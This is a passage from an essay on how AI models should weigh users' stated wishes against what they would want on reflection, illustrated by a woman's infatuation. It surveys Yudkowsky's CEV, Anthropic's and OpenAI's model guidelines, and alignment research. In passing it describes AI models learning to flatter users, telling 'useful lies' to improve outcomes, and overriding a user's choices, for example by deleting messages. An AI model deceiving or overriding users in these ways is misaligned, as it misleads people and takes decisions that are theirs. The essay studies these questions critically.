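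By this rule, a friend could tell Ruth that her colleague has had affairs with two other women in the office, on the assumption that she would want to know. But the friend could not go against her wishes and tell her husband about the dinners on the grounds that deep down she wants to save the marriage. The friend might have another reason to tell him, such as thinking he has a right to know, but would then be acting for his sake and not on Ruth's behalf. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he says he wouldn't murder Steve even to help Fred, because he has ethics of his own. The manager's company could likewise move her employee to another team to protect him, without forming any view of what she really wants.

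Yudkowsky treats a superintelligence differently. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing someone by giving them such a genie and shooting them. He doesn't explain why friends and genies need different precautions, but power is presumably part of the reason. If Ruth ignores a friend's warning, she has weeks to change her mind, whereas a genie could carry out her worst idea at once. A superintelligence might also be able to examine her mind directly, and it wouldn't necessarily share the human urge to meddle.

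For now, the rule for friends seems to suit current AI models better than the rule for genies. The models have more factual knowledge than most friends, but their information about Ruth comes mainly from what she types, so it covers only her side of the story. They can't read her mind the way Yudkowsky's machine reads Fred's. More than a billion people also talk to them, so one mistaken assumption about infatuation could affect many relationships in the same way.

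The rule's obvious drawback is that it lets Ruth make the final decision when her judgement may be at its worst. If Raemon is right, she may reject something she would have accepted easily a month earlier. But relaxing the rule whenever someone seems infatuated would let the friend decide who is infatuated, and people can easily mistake a love they disapprove of for infatuation.

### Informing, delaying, advising and overriding

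Yudkowsky lists several things he could do for Fred, who wants the diamond in box B but has asked for box A. He could open both boxes and let Fred look. He could advise Fred to ask for box B, or just hand it to him. He could destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into it. Or he could let Fred make the mistake, so that Fred learns to choose more carefully.

Opening the boxes requires the least knowledge of what Fred wants. The equivalent with Ruth is to give her information relevant to her choice and let her decide how much it matters. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for AI systems that influence people in this way. They must not act in ways expected to make any belief that shapes a person's preferences less accurate over time. In earlier research, the same team found that mistaken theories shaped students' preferences about education, and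 that correcting the theories changed the preferences. Under the proposed standard, an AI model must not encourage Ruth to believe that a late reply proves her colleague's passion, even if the idea cheers her up.

True information can mislead a person or leave their desires unchanged. A friend can mislead Ruth by telling her only about her colleague's faults, even if those faults are real. Elsie's admirer knew all her faults and still longed for her.

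A friend can ask Ruth to wait without knowing what she will decide, as long as the friend assumes she will judge better once she is calmer. Asking her to wait also fits Yudkowsky's view that a warning needs less certainty than a command. Waiting a night before she sends a declaration of love does her almost no harm. But limerence can last for two years, and by then her colleague may have married someone else, so a long delay can amount to a refusal.

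A friend advising Ruth has to weigh things on her behalf, such as her husband's kindness against her boredom. The friend's own values can easily influence that weighing, so it helps to say what the advice assumes. "If you care most about not hurting him, stop seeing your colleague" states an assumption that Ruth can correct, unlike "You know what you really want."

Overriding her means making the decision for her, for example by deleting her colleague's messages. The case for it depends on how often the friend is right and on how well Ruth can tell good advice from bad. Suppose that Ruth plans to leave her husband, and a friend who thinks this is a mistake is right 70% of the time. If the friend could simply prevent it, she would end up with the right choice 70% of the time. If the friend only advises her, and she takes good advice 80% of the time and bad advice 30% of the time, she makes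 the right choice in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 77%

of cases, because she sometimes catches the friend's mistakes. If infatuation reduces her acceptance of good advice to 40%, the figure falls to 49%, and overriding her looks better.

But that comparison depends on the friend being right 70% of the time. If the friend is right only half the time, overriding Ruth gives the right result 50% of the time, and even the stubborn Ruth does slightly better with advice, at 55%. People who see their own values in someone else's true self are likely to overestimate their accuracy. The comparison also leaves out anything Ruth loses by having someone else run her life, and the difficulty of reversing a decision she doesn't know about. Overriding is easiest to defend when the danger is immediate and almost anyone would later be grateful, such as when someone is about to drink bleach, but an ill-advised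 affair seldom meets those conditions.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

AI models now face this problem every day, because people ask them for help with angry emails, diets and love letters. Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. The document distinguishes what users ask for from the goals behind the request and from the unstated standards they would expect. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them.

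According to the document, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". For example, if someone says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The document leaves the balance between flourishing and autonomy to Claude's judgement. A later web version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, still describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and users as adults who can determine what is good for them. One of its two main writers is Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that an idealised self has authority over the actual person.

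OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that its models should pursue independently. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it requires a model to understand what people intend and value instead of only following their words.

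The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, addresses the gap between decision and volition. The model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or more time to think. Someone might regret an angry email, or see on reflection that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points, but it should not treat a prediction of what users might eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is, in OpenAI's words, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

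This rule allows an AI model to extrapolate a user's wishes to ask a better question, but not to act on them without the user's agreement. If Ruth asks at midnight for help writing a declaration of love, the model could ask whether she would like to read it again in the morning. If she says no, the model should help her write it. The rule resembles Yudkowsky's rule for friends, though OpenAI applies it to systems it expects to become far more capable than a friend.

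Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model can take into account that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption and lets them correct it. In another Model Spec example, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip has a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must keep to those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

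The example most relevant to limerence is a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic explains that the model should ask a simple question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask, because the rule was about impulse orders.

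This means that the person's later decision prevails, after a reminder. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with an earlier instruction that at least makes it considerably harder to change their mind. If the manager tells the model on a calm Sunday not to let her message her employee at night, having to tap once to confirm on Friday will not hold her back for long. But a lock she could not undo would let her Sunday decision completely override what she wants on Friday, when she may have learned something new. A lock that takes a day to open would be a reasonable compromise, because she would have chosen the delay herself and could still change her mind.

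Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies say that their models don't always live up to it.

### Alternatives to extrapolation

Some recent proposals keep CEV's idea that AI should serve what people would want on reflection, but don't try to calculate what that is. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, start from the gap between what people say they want from AI and what they reward. Users say they value honesty but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so models trained on ratings learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to solve people's problems competently, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They think this is the kind of AI people hope for on reflection.

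Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging AI only by outcomes. Inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep to it, so a model trained purely to improve outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. They call flattery, which deceives people to win their approval, the mirror image of paternalism, which deceives them for their own good. Limerence makes such lies especially tempting because it usually ends when hope runs out. A model could probably cure Ruth by falsely telling her that her colleague had laughed about her. Kazeev and Phan would rule this out however well it worked. They would let the model choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not invent facts.

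Their limits give much less guidance on what Ruth should do. They would measure competence by the user's own goal, and where that goal is in dispute, they treat choosing it as a legitimate value judgement. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between her marriage and her longing.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects satisfying preferences as the aim, partly because they change with time and context. It proposes that an AI assistant should follow the standards that make someone a good assistant. People can then agree on how an assistant should behave without knowing what Ruth wants most. For instance, a good assistant would be discreet about her dinners whichever man she chose.

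Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to actively support human flourishing, as long as users define it for themselves. They distinguish guidance that people consent to from goals that somebody else imposes. Some users could authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, and others could choose one that just follows instructions. That choice would settle which kind of help to give a user whose higher-order goals are stable. Ruth's may not be stable, and she could sincerely consent to opposite kinds of help a few months apart.

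Another approach is to ask people which values are wiser instead of inferring the answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests for advice, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews aimed to find what mattered to each person in choosing a response, such as helping the girl make her own choice or helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network with arrows from each value to one judged wiser.

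Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts. The method lets people recognise a wiser value that they had not thought of, which is part of the aim of extrapolation, and they can inspect the result. But the researchers left training a model on the graph to future work. They measured how participants felt about the process, not whether the resulting advice served anyone well. People may also agree that a value is wise for a stranger but reject it when they are infatuated themselves.

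Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the view, which they trace partly to Yudkowsky, that disagreements come from misunderstanding and would disappear if people found the goal that everyone's better self would endorse. They think that societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts between people who go on wanting different things. This is a fair criticism of the hope that extrapolation will produce agreement, but a less fair one of CEV's design, since Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave alone whatever people still disagree about.

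The same idea applies within a person. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue that aligning an AI with someone is difficult partly because people are not aligned with themselves. Different parts of a person want different things, and a powerful assistant that takes instructions from one part may help it defeat the others. Consulting the person's desires about their own desires may not resolve the conflict, because those can conflict too. Ruth, for example, wants to be rid of her longing, but she also wants to be someone who doesn't run from her feelings. Without deciding which side is the real Ruth, an assistant could help her find a settlement both sides could live with, such as having honest conversations with her husband before any more dinners.

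### Whether users are glad later

An AI model can get good ratings during a conversation without serving the user's considered values, especially if users reward agreement. A better test is whether people still endorse the help after acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. The study used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, including cases where Claude wrote personal messages for people to send. Serious cases were a small share of all conversations. Users tended to rate potentially distorting exchanges more favourably than others. But when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, their ratings fell below the usual level, and some expressed regret.

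This fits the worry that people enjoy advice in the moment that they would reject on reflection. The evidence is limited because only some users rate conversations, and those who regret what they did may be more likely to return to say so. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings, perhaps because they never discovered the error.
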